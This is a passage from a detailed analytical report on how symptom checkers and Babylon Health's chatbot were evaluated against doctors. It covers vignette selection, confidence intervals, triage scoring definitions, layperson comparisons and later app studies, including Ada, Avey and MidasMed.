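The *Lancet* letter also pointed out that whoever chose 30 of the 45 Harvard cases for Babylon's test knew what was in them. Babylon had left out the children's cases, the skin conditions and tetanus, none of which its software covered. Johri replied that the Harvard team had likewise tested each symptom checker only on relevant vignettes.

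He was right about the principle, but the amounts differ. The Harvard team had no result for 10% of its possible diagnosis runs, whereas Babylon excluded 15 cases, a third of the total. In the worst case, with all 15 counted as failures, the software's top-1 accuracy would fall from 70% to 47% and its top-3 accuracy from 97% to 64%. That would still be well above the average symptom checker of 2015, but no better than the leading ones.

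### What 100 cases can show

The study's claim of equality depended on small differences, but the 2018 paper contains no statistical tests. Johri defended this by calling the study a pilot, intended as "an initial comparison through statistical summaries". He added that it used about twice as many vignettes as the 2015 Harvard study.

The summaries leave out the statistical uncertainty. For 80 correct answers in 100 cases, the calculated 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 87%. The doctors' average of 83.9% is well inside that range, and their average without Doctor B, 87.3%, is at its upper edge.

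The doctors' scores are uncertain too. Their percentages correspond to 328 correct lists in 396 consultations, or 83%. If each consultation is treated as independent, the difference in recall plausibly lies between a 6-point lead for the software and a 12-point lead for the doctors. Without Doctor B, the range is from a 1-point lead for the software to a 16-point lead for the doctors. These ranges are rough because the software and the doctors saw the same patients, but they show that the study could not distinguish equal performance from a substantial advantage for the doctors.

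Researchers would need about 1,400 independent cases for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 84%. Failing to find a difference in 100 cases is much weaker evidence than showing that any difference is too small to matter. To show that, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, such as five percentage points, and then collect enough data to rule it out.

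Each vignette fixed the patient's age and sex, so adding more cases would not have shown whether the advice changed with the patient's sex alone. David Watkins, a cancer doctor who criticised Babylon on Twitter under the name Dr Murphy, later varied the sex of a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea, Undark reports. For a woman, the chatbot suggested depression or a panic attack. For an otherwise identical man, it also suggested serious heart problems and advised going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance. Babylon defended the symptom checker's performance but acknowledged that bias in healthcare was an issue. One such pair can't show how often the problem occurred, but it can reveal a kind of error that an average over 100 unrelated patients would hide.

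### A narrower claim

The *Lancet* letter concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the software could perform better than doctors "in any realistic situation", and that the software might perform significantly worse. Johri objected that Babylon had never intended to claim that it was better in natural settings. This is a fair reply about diagnosis, where the paper claimed only comparable accuracy, though it did describe the software's triage advice as safer on average. But the letter's suggestion that the software might be significantly worse also challenges the claim of comparable accuracy.

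Babylon's public claims became more modest. In June, the company had said that anyone, whatever their location or wealth, could have advice on a par with that of top-rated clinicians. In November, a spokesperson told *The Times* that the chatbot had performed on par with doctors "on specific primary care cases under test conditions", as Postelnicu reported in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*. The November claim is close to what the study supports, if "on par" means only that the study found no clear difference between the chatbot and the doctors.

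Sam Finnikin, a GP and researcher at the University of Birmingham, complained in *Babylon's 'chatbot' claims were no more than clever PR* that the company had formatted its paper to look like a journal article, with "Babylon Health" where the journal's name would be, although it had no peer review or statement of conflicts of interest. Babylon responded, correctly, that sharing early findings was standard practice, and promised a more extensive, peer-reviewed study later that year. Megan Mahoney, the Stanford co-author, afterwards called the paper "great for an internal validation study", but told Undark that she would never consider bringing such software into a medical practice based on that paper alone.

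### The journal version

The peer-reviewed paper appeared in November 2020, in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*. It reported the June 2018 experiment again, with the same main results, instead of a larger one. The changes that Baker and colleagues made answer some of the criticisms:

| | 2018 paper | 2020 journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 51 cases, with the 72% pass mark for comparison | Removed |
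| Uncertainty | No intervals | 95% intervals for the doctors' averages, but not for the software |
| Test cases | One published example | All the role-play vignettes in a supplement |
| Conflicts of interest | No separate statement | Eight of the nine authors are current or former Babylon employees |
| Authors from outside Babylon | Three of 13 | One of nine |
| Triage claim in the abstract | Safer than doctors on average | Comparable to doctors |

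The software's recall of 80.0% falls inside the interval for the doctors' average, 75.6% to 92.3%, which is wide because the seven doctors differed so much. An interval for the software would have been about as wide, so the article does not establish that the two were equally good. It also contains no statistical test of the difference.

Publishing the vignettes was the most useful change, because other researchers could now judge the cases and give them to other doctors or apps. Baker and colleagues say the supplement also includes more details about the participants. Coiera had asked for the diagnostic model so that others could check it, but the article describes how the model works and gives the range of disease rates it used, which is not enough to rebuild it.

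The article's other changes are smaller. The 2018 paper called the result on the 30 Harvard cases a "significant" improvement over earlier symptom checkers. The article changes this to "considerable", which avoids suggesting a statistical test. It also omits the paper's acknowledgement that the study had too little data to test why the raters disagreed.

### What became of Babylon

The company kept growing after the dispute. It raised $550 million in 2019 and was valued at $4.2 billion when it listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021, according to Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023). Most of its revenue eventually came from American health contracts. Its costs also grew, and Parsa admitted in 2022 that the company lost money on every patient in Britain. Its contract with an NHS trust in Wolverhampton ended eight years early, after only 5,000 people had registered,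 according to LSE.

Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who had worked on Babylon's software, said after the company's collapse that it had oversold its technology from the beginning. He told Sifted that when he joined in 2016, the chatbot ran on a spreadsheet of clinical pathways written by junior doctors. He also told MedCity News, in *Babylon Health's CEO 'Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes'*, that the company had cherry-picked the exam questions. Harvey left in late 2017, before the test, so his account is more reliable on the early software than on the 2018 study.

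He also said that Babylon later removed all its online material about the exam. Two former senior employees told Sifted that a product demonstration Parsa presented at the 2018 event with the words "None of this is a show" was a mock-up by a marketing firm. One of them said that Babylon took down the video of the speech after criticism for calling the chatbot a diagnostic tool. Babylon said at the time that it often replaced old content.

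In August 2023, a rescue merger fell through and Babylon closed its American business. An American company, eMed, bought the British clinical services, and the following month it acquired GP at Hand, Babylon's NHS practice, according to NHS For Sale's *Babylon Health*. The division that held the symptom checker went into administration, according to Nicol-Schwarz's *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business* (2023). By October, the parts sold had brought in less than $7 million, Sifted reported.

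## How triage advice was scored and how accurate it was

In 2018 Babylon made a stronger claim about its software's triage than about its diagnoses, saying the triage advice was safer than doctors' on average. The Harvard studies can't be used to test that claim, because the doctors in the 2016 letter only named conditions and did not say where the patients should go. Of the four studies, only Babylon's two compared doctors with software on triage, and their results depend heavily on what the company counted as a good answer.

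### Exact matches and what they hide

The 2015 Harvard audit sorted all advice into three levels, which Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021) describe in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*. Emergency care meant calling an ambulance, going to an emergency department or seeing a GP immediately. Non-emergency care ranged from phoning a family doctor to visiting a specialist or an urgent care centre. Self-care meant staying at home or going to a pharmacy.

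The audit counted advice as correct only if it matched the level of care in the reference answer. The man with sudden flank pain needed emergency care, so the audit treated advice to see a doctor this week as just as wrong as advice to rest at home. It also gave no credit for sending someone with a cold to a doctor, although the only harm might be a wasted appointment.

For this reason, researchers also count overtriage and undertriage separately, or reduce the three levels to the question of whether a patient needs emergency care. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that a tool sends to emergency care, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not send there. A tool that always recommends emergency care has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

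*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* breaks down the 2015 results for the 11 tools that could recommend all three levels:

| Advice in 2015 | Emergencies (130 runs) | Non-emergencies (128 runs) | Self-care cases (127 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 103 | 41 | 23 |
| Non-emergency care | 22 | 74 | 46 |
| Self-care | 5 | 13 | 58 |

These tools gave the right advice in 235 of 385 runs, or 61%. Their advice was too urgent in 110 runs and not urgent enough in 40. They recommended emergency care in 103 of the 130 emergency runs, a sensitivity of 79%, and did not recommend it in 191 of the other 255, a specificity of 75%.

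Researchers still have to decide which level each piece of advice belongs to. Advice to visit an urgent care clinic, for instance, could count as emergency or non-emergency care. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* suggests counting "be seen within a day" as non-emergency care, then repeating the calculation counting it as emergency care to see whether the result changes.

### The 2015 results

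Semigran and colleagues found that triage advice was right in 57% of 532 runs across the 15 tools that gave it (95% interval 52% to 61%). The advice was right in 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergencies and 33% of self-care cases.

The self-care result was poor partly because four tools, Isabel, Symcat, Symptomate and iTriage, never recommended self-care and so got every such case wrong. The other 11 tools were right in only 58 of 127 self-care runs, or 46%. In 23 of the 127, the tool sent a patient who could have stayed at home to emergency care.

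Individual tools ranged from 33% to 78%. The lowest score belonged to iTriage, which recommended emergency care for every patient and was therefore right in 14 of 43 cases. A third of the Harvard cases are emergencies, so anyone can score 33% on them by giving that answer without reading the symptoms. The highest belonged to Harvard Medical School's own Family Health Guide. (Schmieding and colleagues give it 80%, or 32 of 40 cases, a difference of one case.)

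The symptom checkers that were best at diagnosis were not the best at triage. Harvard's announcement, in Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015), lists Isabel, iTriage, Mayo Clinic and Symcat as the best at diagnosis, and Healthychildren.org, Steps2Care and Symptify as the best at triage. Mayo Clinic's tool was not among the 15 that gave triage advice, but Isabel, iTriage and Symcat all scored below average for triage, and none had a self-care option. Ownership seemed to matter more for triage than for diagnosis, where it made little difference. Comstock reports an average triage accuracy of 68% for healthcare providers' tools, 59% for private companies' and 43% for those of insurers and governments.

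The announcement also described the tools as roughly equivalent to the telephone triage lines that doctors' practices use, and as better than search engines, which led people with urgent symptoms to content recommending emergency treatment only 64% of the time. Those figures come from other studies with other patients. *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* (Kopka, Feufel and colleagues, 2022) cites an accuracy of about 71% for telephone triage, with undertriage in 12% of cases. The 2015 tools undertriaged slightly less often, in 49 of 532 runs (9%), but overtriaged in 182 (34%).

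### A different mix of patients

The even split between the three levels, which critics consider unrepresentative, has a large effect on the overall score. Suppose that 5% of a tool's users have emergencies, 35% need a non-urgent appointment and 60% can look after themselves. With the accuracy that the audit found at each level, the average tool would score:

0.05 × 80% + 0.35 × 55% + 0.60 × 33% = 43%

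The tools would be no worse than before, but more of the cases would be ones they handle badly. On the same mix of cases, the accuracy of a tool that always recommended emergency care would drop from 33% to 5%. A tool that always told people to stay at home would rise from 33% to 60%, which is 17 points above the average tool, even though it would miss every emergency.

A symptom checker can have high overall accuracy and still give dangerous advice. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* recommends also reporting accuracy at each triage level, the share of advice that is safe, and the tendency to overtriage. It leaves open whether correctness should be the main outcome, since the advice's effects on patients and demand for care may matter more.

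### Babylon's first test against doctors and nurses

Babylon's 2016 study, with 12 doctors and 17 nurses, had reference answers at five levels of urgency. Middleton and colleagues grouped these into the same three levels as the Harvard audit, so confusing an urgent GP appointment with a routine one did not count as an error.

The paper reports percentages for each level of urgency, and these fit only one set of counts:

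| | babylon check | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 102 cases | 90 (88.2%) | 79 (77.5%) | 75 (73.5%) |
| Correct, 17 emergencies | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Correct, 47 GP cases | 39 | 33 | 31 |
| Correct, 38 self-care cases | 34 | 32 | 30 |
| Other patients sent to emergency care | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Average time (minutes:seconds) | 1:07 | 3:12 | 2:27 |

The doctors' triage accuracy is 75.5% in the paper's text but 77.5% in its table. The table's figure matches the results for the three triage levels, which add up to 79 correct cases.

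The app missed none of the 17 emergencies and raised slightly fewer false alarms than the doctors or nurses, so sending more people to hospital does not explain why it caught more emergencies than they did. On these cases, it avoided the excessive caution of the tools in the Harvard audit, as Middleton and colleagues had intended. They had cited the tool that always recommended emergency care as a warning.

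The samples are small, however, so an app that catches 17 out of 17 emergencies could still miss as many as one in five in the long run. The app's lead over the doctors is 11 cases. If the two sets of answers were independent, the true lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. Middleton and colleagues report a significance test for speed but not for accuracy.

Some of the doctors' 23 errors may also have been disagreements with the three clinicians who set the reference answers. The Imperial College study of 139 vignettes later found that GPs differ widely about urgency, so a competent doctor could be marked wrong for a defensible opinion.

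Babylon also reviewed whether each answer was clinically safe, regardless of whether it matched the reference answer. The reviewers judged all of the app's answers safe, including those for two cases it had undertriaged, because they considered self-care medically reasonable in both. They judged two of the doctors' answers and three of the nurses' answers unsafe, although each group had missed three emergencies. The review was internal, and Middleton and colleagues do not report blinding the reviewers to which answers came from the app, so the claim of 100% safety carries less weight than the exact matches.

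Middleton and colleagues wrote that the app did significantly better than the average tool of 2015 on the 33 Harvard cases, but they left those results for a later version of the paper.

### "Safe" and "appropriate"

For the 2018 role-played consultations, the judge, Benjamin White, had set a range of acceptable advice for each case. Razzaki and colleagues called advice "safe" if it was at least as urgent as his minimum, and "appropriate" if it fell within his range. Suppose that he would accept either kind of GP appointment for a certain patient:

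| Advice | Safe | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | yes | no |
| Go to A&E | yes | no |
| See a GP within six hours | yes | yes |
| See a GP within a week | yes | yes |
| Go to a pharmacy | no | no |
| Self-care | no | no |

Under these definitions, a chatbot that told everyone to call an ambulance would be 100% safe, so the two measures are informative only together. Advice that is safe but not appropriate is too urgent. The share of overtriage is therefore safety minus appropriateness, and the share of undertriage is the share of advice that is not safe.

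By White's ranges, the software's advice was safe in 97.0% of cases and the doctors' in 93.1% on average. It was appropriate in 90.0% and 90.5%. Three of Babylon's own GPs also set ranges, and most of the scores based on them were lower. The next table converts all the results into the three possible outcomes:

| Who set the range | Whose advice | Not urgent enough | Appropriate | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
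| White | Software | 3.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| | Doctors | 6.9% | 90.5% | 2.6% |
| Babylon's GP 1 | Software | 10.0% | 74.0% | 16.0% |
| | Doctors | 10.8% | 83.5% | 5.7% |
| Babylon's GP 2 | Software | 19.0% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| | Doctors | 24.7% | 71.5% | 3.8% |
| Babylon's GP 3 | Software | 10.0% | 81.0% | 9.0% |
| | Doctors | 12.9% | 83.6% | 3.5% |

By White's standard, software and doctors each gave unacceptable advice in roughly one case in ten. The software mostly advised too much urgency, while the doctors mostly advised too little. This difference favours the software if missed emergencies do more harm than unnecessary visits. But it partly reflects Babylon's choice of how heavily to penalise urgent advice, since a lower penalty makes any such system "safer" in the sense that it understates urgency less often.

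The software's safety advantage is also uncertain. White found 3 unsafe answers in the software's 100 cases and 29 in the doctors' 396 consultations. If we treat these results as independent, the true difference could be anything from a 2-point lead for the doctors to an 8-point lead for the software. One of the seven doctors, Doctor C, beat the software on both measures, with 100% of answers safe and 93.8% appropriate.

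Razzaki and colleagues described the in-house GPs' results as consistent with White's and the loss of appropriateness as slight. That description is hard to accept for the results under GP 1's ranges, where the software's advice was 9.5 points less appropriate than the doctors' and less than one point safer. Without Doctor B, the other six doctors average 90.8% for safety under GP 1's ranges, just above the software's 90.0%. Under GP 2's ranges, however, the software did better than the doctors on both measures.

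Safety scores depended more on which judge set the minimum acceptable urgency than on whether the advice came from software or doctors. The share of the software's advice that was not urgent enough ranged from 3% to 19% depending on the judge, while the software and the doctors never differed by more than 6 points under the same judge. The software scored higher on safety under all four judges, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size.

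Other researchers define "safe" more loosely. According to *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems*, the 2020 comparison of eight apps by the company behind Ada counted advice as safe if it was at most one level less urgent than the reference answer. An app could therefore give advice one level too low every time and still score 100% for safety. Safety percentages from different studies can't be compared without checking how each study defined "safe".

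### The judgement of ordinary people

Schmieding and colleagues argued that it is also useful to compare symptom checkers with what their users would decide without them, much as researchers test a new medicine against a placebo. In March 2020 the team gave the 45 Harvard cases, reworded in plain English, to 91 American adults with no professional medical training. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They received $4, and another $3 if they got at least 58% of the cases right.

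| Correct advice, average | 15 symptom checkers (2015) | 91 laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 80.6% | 67.5% |
| Non-emergencies | 58.5% | 68.4% |
| Self-care cases | 30.6% | 46.7% |
| All cases | 58.0% | 60.9% |

(The symptom checkers' figures differ slightly from the Harvard team's because Schmieding and colleagues gave each tool equal weight, however many cases it had assessed.)

The average tool was no better than the average layperson overall. It was better at recognising emergencies but raised more false alarms. The tools sent self-care cases to emergency care in 25% of runs, compared with 4% for laypeople.

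Averages matter little to someone who uses one tool, so the team compared each tool with the same 91 people on exactly the cases that the tool had assessed:

| Tool | Correct | Score | Laypeople on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Family Health Guide | 32 of 40 | 80.0% | 59.5% |
| Healthy Children | 11 of 15 | 73.3% | 49.9% |
| Steps2Care | 30 of 42 | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| Symptify | 28 of 40 | 70.0% | 60.2% |
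| Symptomate | 9 of 14 | 64.3% | 60.9% |
| Doctor Diagnose | 10 of 16 | 62.5% | 69.5% |
| Drugs.com | 25 of 42 | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| FreeMD | 26 of 44 | 59.1% | 60.2% |
| Family Doctor | 22 of 41 | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Early Doc | 9 of 17 | 52.9% | 63.4% |
| NHS | 23 of 44 | 52.3% | 62.0% |
| Isabel | 23 of 45 | 51.1% | 60.9% |
| Symcat | 20 of 45 | 44.4% | 60.9% |
| Healthwise | 19 of 44 | 43.2% | 61.2% |
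| iTriage | 14 of 43 | 32.6% | 60.5% |

Five tools beat the average layperson, and the best four beat nearly all participants. The last column also corrects for differences in how hard each tool's cases were. Doctor Diagnose scored above the average for all tools, but it had assessed only 16 cases, and the laypeople scored even higher on those. Healthy Children assessed only children's cases, which the laypeople found unusually hard.

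Tools and people tended to fail on different cases, so a person using a good tool might do better than either alone, but only if that person asks for help when they need it. Kopka, Feufel and colleagues reanalysed the survey and found that participants felt rather or very certain about 79% of their wrong answers. Participants were certain more often when they overtriaged than when they undertriaged, so the people most likely to make a needless visit may be among the least likely to look for advice.

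The survey probably overstates laypeople's accuracy somewhat. The researchers paid participants for accuracy and excluded 41 people who failed at least one of five attention checks. Participants were also reading about symptoms, not experiencing them, and fear or denial can distort the judgement of someone who is ill. Schmieding and colleagues suggest that their results apply best to people deciding on behalf of someone else.

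### The same cases five years later

In 2020 a team that included several of the same researchers repeated the Harvard audit with 22 symptom checkers. The median tool gave the right advice in 55.8% of cases, compared with 59.1% in 2015. This near standstill hides a large change in the kind of mistake. The table covers the 17 tools that could recommend all three levels:

| Advice in 2020 | Emergencies (202 runs) | Non-emergencies (205 runs) | Self-care cases (193 runs) |
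|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 116 | 26 | 6 |
| Non-emergency care | 80 | 147 | 99 |
| Self-care | 6 | 32 | 88 |

Between 2015 and 2020, pooled sensitivity for emergencies fell from 79% to 57%, while specificity rose from 75% to 92%. The median tool's sensitivity fell further, from 85.7% to 51.9%. The 2015 tools overtriaged almost three times as often as they undertriaged, but in 2020 the two errors were nearly equal, at 131 and 118. For 80 of the 86 missed emergencies, the tools recommended a non-urgent appointment, which would have delayed care. They advised staying at home for the other 6.

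The assumed mix of 5% emergencies, 35% non-emergencies and 60% self-care shows what this change could mean for 1,000 users, 50 of whom have an emergency:

| | 2015 tools | 2020 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 40 | 29 |
| Emergencies missed | 10 | 21 |
| Other users sent to emergency care | 221 | 63 |
| Correct advice, all users | 52% | 55% |

The newer tools would spare 158 people a needless emergency visit but miss 11 more emergencies, doubling the number missed. The overall score would rise by three points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a delay does and how crowded the emergency departments are.

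The 2020 team switched from scoring the most urgent advice to scoring the advice for the first diagnosis, but this can't explain the drop in sensitivity. Two of the three apps affected, K Health and WebMD, are not in the table because they never recommended self-care. The third, HealthTap, accounts for at most 15 of the 202 emergency runs. Even if the old rule changed all 15 from wrong to right, sensitivity would reach only 65%.

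The choice of tools is a more likely cause. Only 8 of the 15 triaging tools from 2015 were still available, and the best of the 15, the HMS Family Health Guide, was gone. The team also left out apps with fewer than 100,000 downloads or a rating below four stars. Users may give poor ratings to an app that keeps sending them to hospital, so the rating filter may have favoured less cautious apps. Among the eight tools that both teams tested, median accuracy rose slightly, from 55.9% to 58.3%.

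One person, who was not a native English speaker, entered all the cases in 2020, which could also have affected the results. But *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* reanalysed data from a separate Australian test and found the same pattern, with a median sensitivity of 61.5% and specificity of 95.5%. One person's input mistakes are unlikely to explain both results.

By 2020 the tools' accuracy and errors had come to resemble those of the laypeople in Schmieding's survey. Four of the 22 tools (Mayo, Ada, Isabel and Healthwise) were better than the median layperson at deciding whether a case was an emergency, as measured by accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Five others (Healthy Children, NHS, Drugs.com, Healthily and Earlydoc) were better at deciding whether a case needed professional care at all. No tool was better at both. Isabel still had no self-care option, so it was bound to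 get a third of the cases wrong when scored on an exact match, yet it was among the best at telling users whether to go to hospital.

### The right diagnosis with the wrong advice

How well a tool diagnosed barely predicted how well it triaged. When the 2020 tools listed the correct condition first, their triage advice was still wrong in 88 of 234 runs (38%). The share was the same in the 2015 data (57 of 151).

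Some of these mismatches can reflect sound medical judgment. In the earlier example of chest pressure and sweating, acid reflux was the most likely condition, but a 30% chance of a heart attack meant the right advice was to go to hospital. If the reference answers are reflux and self-care, an app that lists reflux first but recommends hospital is marked wrong on triage despite its correct diagnosis. This could account for much of the 2015 result, where 52 of the 57 errors were overtriage.

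Misdiagnosis can't explain the 42 errors in 2020 where a tool identified the condition but recommended too little care. Countries differ over which complaints need a doctor's appointment, and some apps may have followed the customs of another health system. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* argues that these differences don't explain errors about emergencies, which health systems define in much the same way. In 24 of the 88 mismatches, the tool was wrong about whether the patient needed emergency care.

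### Cases that people had already triaged wrongly

Researchers at Platform24, which makes a symptom checker that most Swedish regions use, published *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* in 2025. They took 146 reports of telephone triage mistakes that had harmed patients or could have, turned 69 into vignettes and discarded the rest, mostly for lack of information. Seven physicians then entered each vignette into the app.

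The app chose the right one of five urgency levels in 356 of 390 runs (91%), and its advice was at least as urgent as the reference answer in 365 (94%). The case mix again explains much of why these figures are far higher than those of 2015 and 2020. The right answer was "immediate" in 294 of the 390 runs, so an app that always gave that answer would have scored 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety. In the other 96 runs, the app was right 76% of the time. No case called for self-care, the category in which the earlier tools had done worst.

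The reference answers also favoured the app. Three of the study's own authors set them using the Swedish guidelines for telephone triage, and the app's rules come from the same guidelines. The test therefore measured mainly how accurately the app applied those guidelines. This is still useful, because an earlier study of Swedish malpractice claims had found that telephone staff often made mistakes by not following the guidelines or not listening to the caller.

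The researchers left out 93 of the original 483 runs. Of these, 35 belonged to five vignettes that were too vague to have one right answer. In the other 58, the physicians had added or omitted symptoms. The researchers checked the inputs more closely when the app's advice was wrong, so they were more likely to find a reason to discard those runs. If all 58 counted as failures, accuracy would be 79%. The researchers point out that the app's advice suited the symptoms actually entered in all 58 runs.

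All 25 cases of undertriage came from four vignettes. Two described children with unusual thirst or frequent urination, possible signs of diabetes. Under the guidelines, a clinician should see such a child within a few hours, but the developers had deliberately allowed 24 hours if the child had no other warning signs. In the other two, gaps in the app's rules kept it from asking a necessary question. A rule-based app repeats such an error with every patient who gives the same answers, whereas a nurse who mishandles one call may get the next one right. Once someone finds the app's error, the developers can correct it for all patients at once.

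## The same kind of test with later apps and language models

Doctors were far better than the software at naming the condition in the Harvard comparison, but about level with it in Babylon's. Other teams have since run similar tests on newer apps and on language models, the programs that learn from very large amounts of text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these teams had no app of their own, while others worked for the maker of a product they tested.

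### Tests by teams without an app

In *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice* (2020), Hill, Sim and Mills tested 36 free symptom checkers available in Australia, 27 of which gave diagnoses. They adapted 30 of the Harvard cases and added 18 new ones, some about illnesses specific to Australia. The tools put the correct condition first in 36% of 1,170 runs and among the first three in 52%, close to the 2015 results of 34% and 51%.

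Individual tools ranged from 12% to 61%. They did far worse on uncommon conditions, listing the correct diagnosis first in only 7 of 184 runs. One tool listed no possible causes for chest pain, sweating and breathlessness together, but 51 for chest pain alone, with heart attack second. The eight tools whose makers said they used artificial intelligence did better than the rest (46% against 32%), but all eight also asked for the user's age and sex, which may have helped.

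In 2020 a British team ran 50 cases, 44 of them taken directly from the Harvard set, through 12 tools. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* describes this test as industry-funded but external. It reports that the tools listed the correct condition first in 206 of 548 runs, or 37.7%, and concludes that their diagnostic accuracy had hardly changed since 2015.

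That percentage is too low because three of the 12 tools gave only triage advice. The other nine could have produced at most 450 runs, which would make the score 46%, or 52% if all 52 incomplete runs came from those nine. A figure in that range fits better with *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, where the median tool listed the correct diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases in 2015 and 45.5% in 2020. So the apps had probably improved somewhat, though most were still well behind the Harvard doctors' 72%. The best tool in the British test also scored 72% and asked 46 questions on average, while the worst scored 22% and asked fewer than ten.

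Wallace and colleagues found average top-1 accuracy between 19% and 38% in the studies they reviewed, and rated six of the ten studies at high risk of bias in at least one respect. Their range for triage, 49% to 90%, looks too encouraging because the 90%, from a study by the company behind Ada, is the share of advice that was "safe" under that study's loose definition. The next highest average is 67%.

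That study was also the only one of the ten that gave its cases to doctors. The others can show whether apps improved, but not whether doctors would still have done better. *Will online symptom checkers improve health care in Australia?* (Dunn, 2020), an editorial on the Australian results, offered a general estimate that health professionals misdiagnose about 5% of patients, and symptom checkers 39% to 88%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because doctors make many more errors than that on short written cases. In the 2016 letter, their first answer was wrong 28% of the time.

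### Ada's eight apps and seven GPs

*How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020) tested eight apps and seven GPs on 200 cases. Most of the team worked for Ada Health in Berlin. Hamish Fraser, who had criticised Babylon's study in *The Lancet*, was among those who did not.

Of the 200 cases, 64 were based on real calls to NHS Direct, a former British telephone advice line. Jean Challiner, a physician commissioned by Ada, wrote the other 136 with two Ada employees. Outside doctors then revised all the cases and set the reference answers. Challiner played every patient over the phone, so the GPs had to ask for the history, as Babylon had said a fair test should require. Eight other GPs entered the cases into the apps. A panel judged whether each answer was correct without knowing its source.

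The last column of the table divides each app's correct answers by the number of cases for which it offered any diagnosis.

| | Cases with a diagnosis | Top-3 accuracy, all 200 cases | Top-3 accuracy, cases with a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven GPs, average | – | 82.1% | – |
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 71% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 49% |
| K Health | 74.5% | 36.0% | 48% |
| Mediktor | 80.5% | 36.0% | 45% |
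| WebMD | 93.0% | 35.5% | 38% |
| Babylon | 51.5% | 32.0% | 62% |
| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 45% |
| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 36% |

Every GP put the correct condition first more often than every app did. Ada came closest, and its top-3 score did not differ significantly from those of several GPs. Babylon's app ranked sixth on all 200 cases but second on the cases where it offered a diagnosis, so much of its low rank came from cases where it gave no answer.

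Four of the seven GPs had once worked for Ada's telehealth service, which would be more worrying if the GPs had done worse than Ada's app. A company has little reason to make doctors look better than its own product, so the GPs' lead is the most believable result in the study.

The GPs' top-1 accuracy was 15 points lower on the cases from real calls than on the others. Ada and Buoy also did substantially worse on them. Callers may describe illness less clearly than a vignette author does, though the two sets of cases also differed in their mix of diseases.

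### Two products that beat the average doctor

Jones and Jones reported in 2022 that their prototype, MidasMed, was more accurate than doctors on 30 of the Harvard cases. They took the figures for doctors and for Babylon from Babylon's own study and tested the other apps themselves.

| | Cases | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MidasMed | 30 | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Babylon's three doctors | 30 each | 75.3% | 90.3% |
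| Ada | 30 | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Babylon | 30 | 70.0% | 96.7% |
| Symptomate | 30 | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| WebMD | 30 | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| Buoy | 21 | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| Isabel | 30 | 50.0% | 70.0% |

The comparison with doctors is less direct than it looks in the table, because the two companies did not use the same 30 cases. Each left out the cases its own software did not cover, but MidasMed's makers kept three of the children's cases that Babylon had dropped and changed the patients' ages to 18.

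MidasMed also had fewer wrong diagnoses to choose from. It covered 200 families of disorders, which its makers estimate is about half of what a competent primary care doctor should recognise. If a rare lung disease is not on the program's list, the program cannot mistake bronchitis for it. Jones and Jones accept that accuracy might fall as they add conditions, but they doubt that rare ones would displace the common illnesses in these cases.

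Most of the rivals scored far above the 2015 average, and Jones and Jones give reasons other than better software. One of the pair, a physician, entered the cases. When an app required a fact that the case didn't contain, he answered as a typical patient with the correct condition would. This favoured all the apps, including MidasMed, so it doesn't explain MidasMed's lead, but it makes the scores a poor guide to the results a patient would get.

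Hammoud and colleagues, the makers of Avey, ran a much larger test with 400 cases. Three of their own physicians compiled the cases from medical websites and exam materials, and at least five of seven outside doctors had to approve each one. They then tested six apps and three family doctors, who read the cases on a screen without looking anything up. The table shows scores calculated from the published margins between Avey and the other apps, along with the results from Ada's study.

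| | Top-1, Avey's study | Top-3, Avey's study | Top-3, Ada's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' average | 61.2% | 72.5% | 82.1% |
| Avey | 67.5% | 87.3% | – |
| Ada | 54.2% | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| K Health | 27.8% | 39.0% | 36.0% |
| Buoy | 26.0% | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| WebMD | 24.5% | 40.7% | 35.5% |
| Babylon | 2.2% | 2.5% | 32.0% |

Avey's top-1 accuracy was six percentage points higher than the doctors' average. But that average came from only three doctors, who scored 49.7%, 61.3% and 72.5%, so replacing one of them could have reversed the result. The best doctor beat Avey, and the worst scored lower than Ada.

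Avey's larger lead in top-3 accuracy is partly due to its longer lists. The doctors gained almost nothing when the limit rose from three suggestions to five (72.5% to 72.9%), which suggests they seldom offered more than three. Their lists were also much more precise, with 70% of the conditions they named appearing in the reference list, compared with 44% of Avey's. The doctors led by less than a point on the F1 score.

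### When the maker's own app comes first

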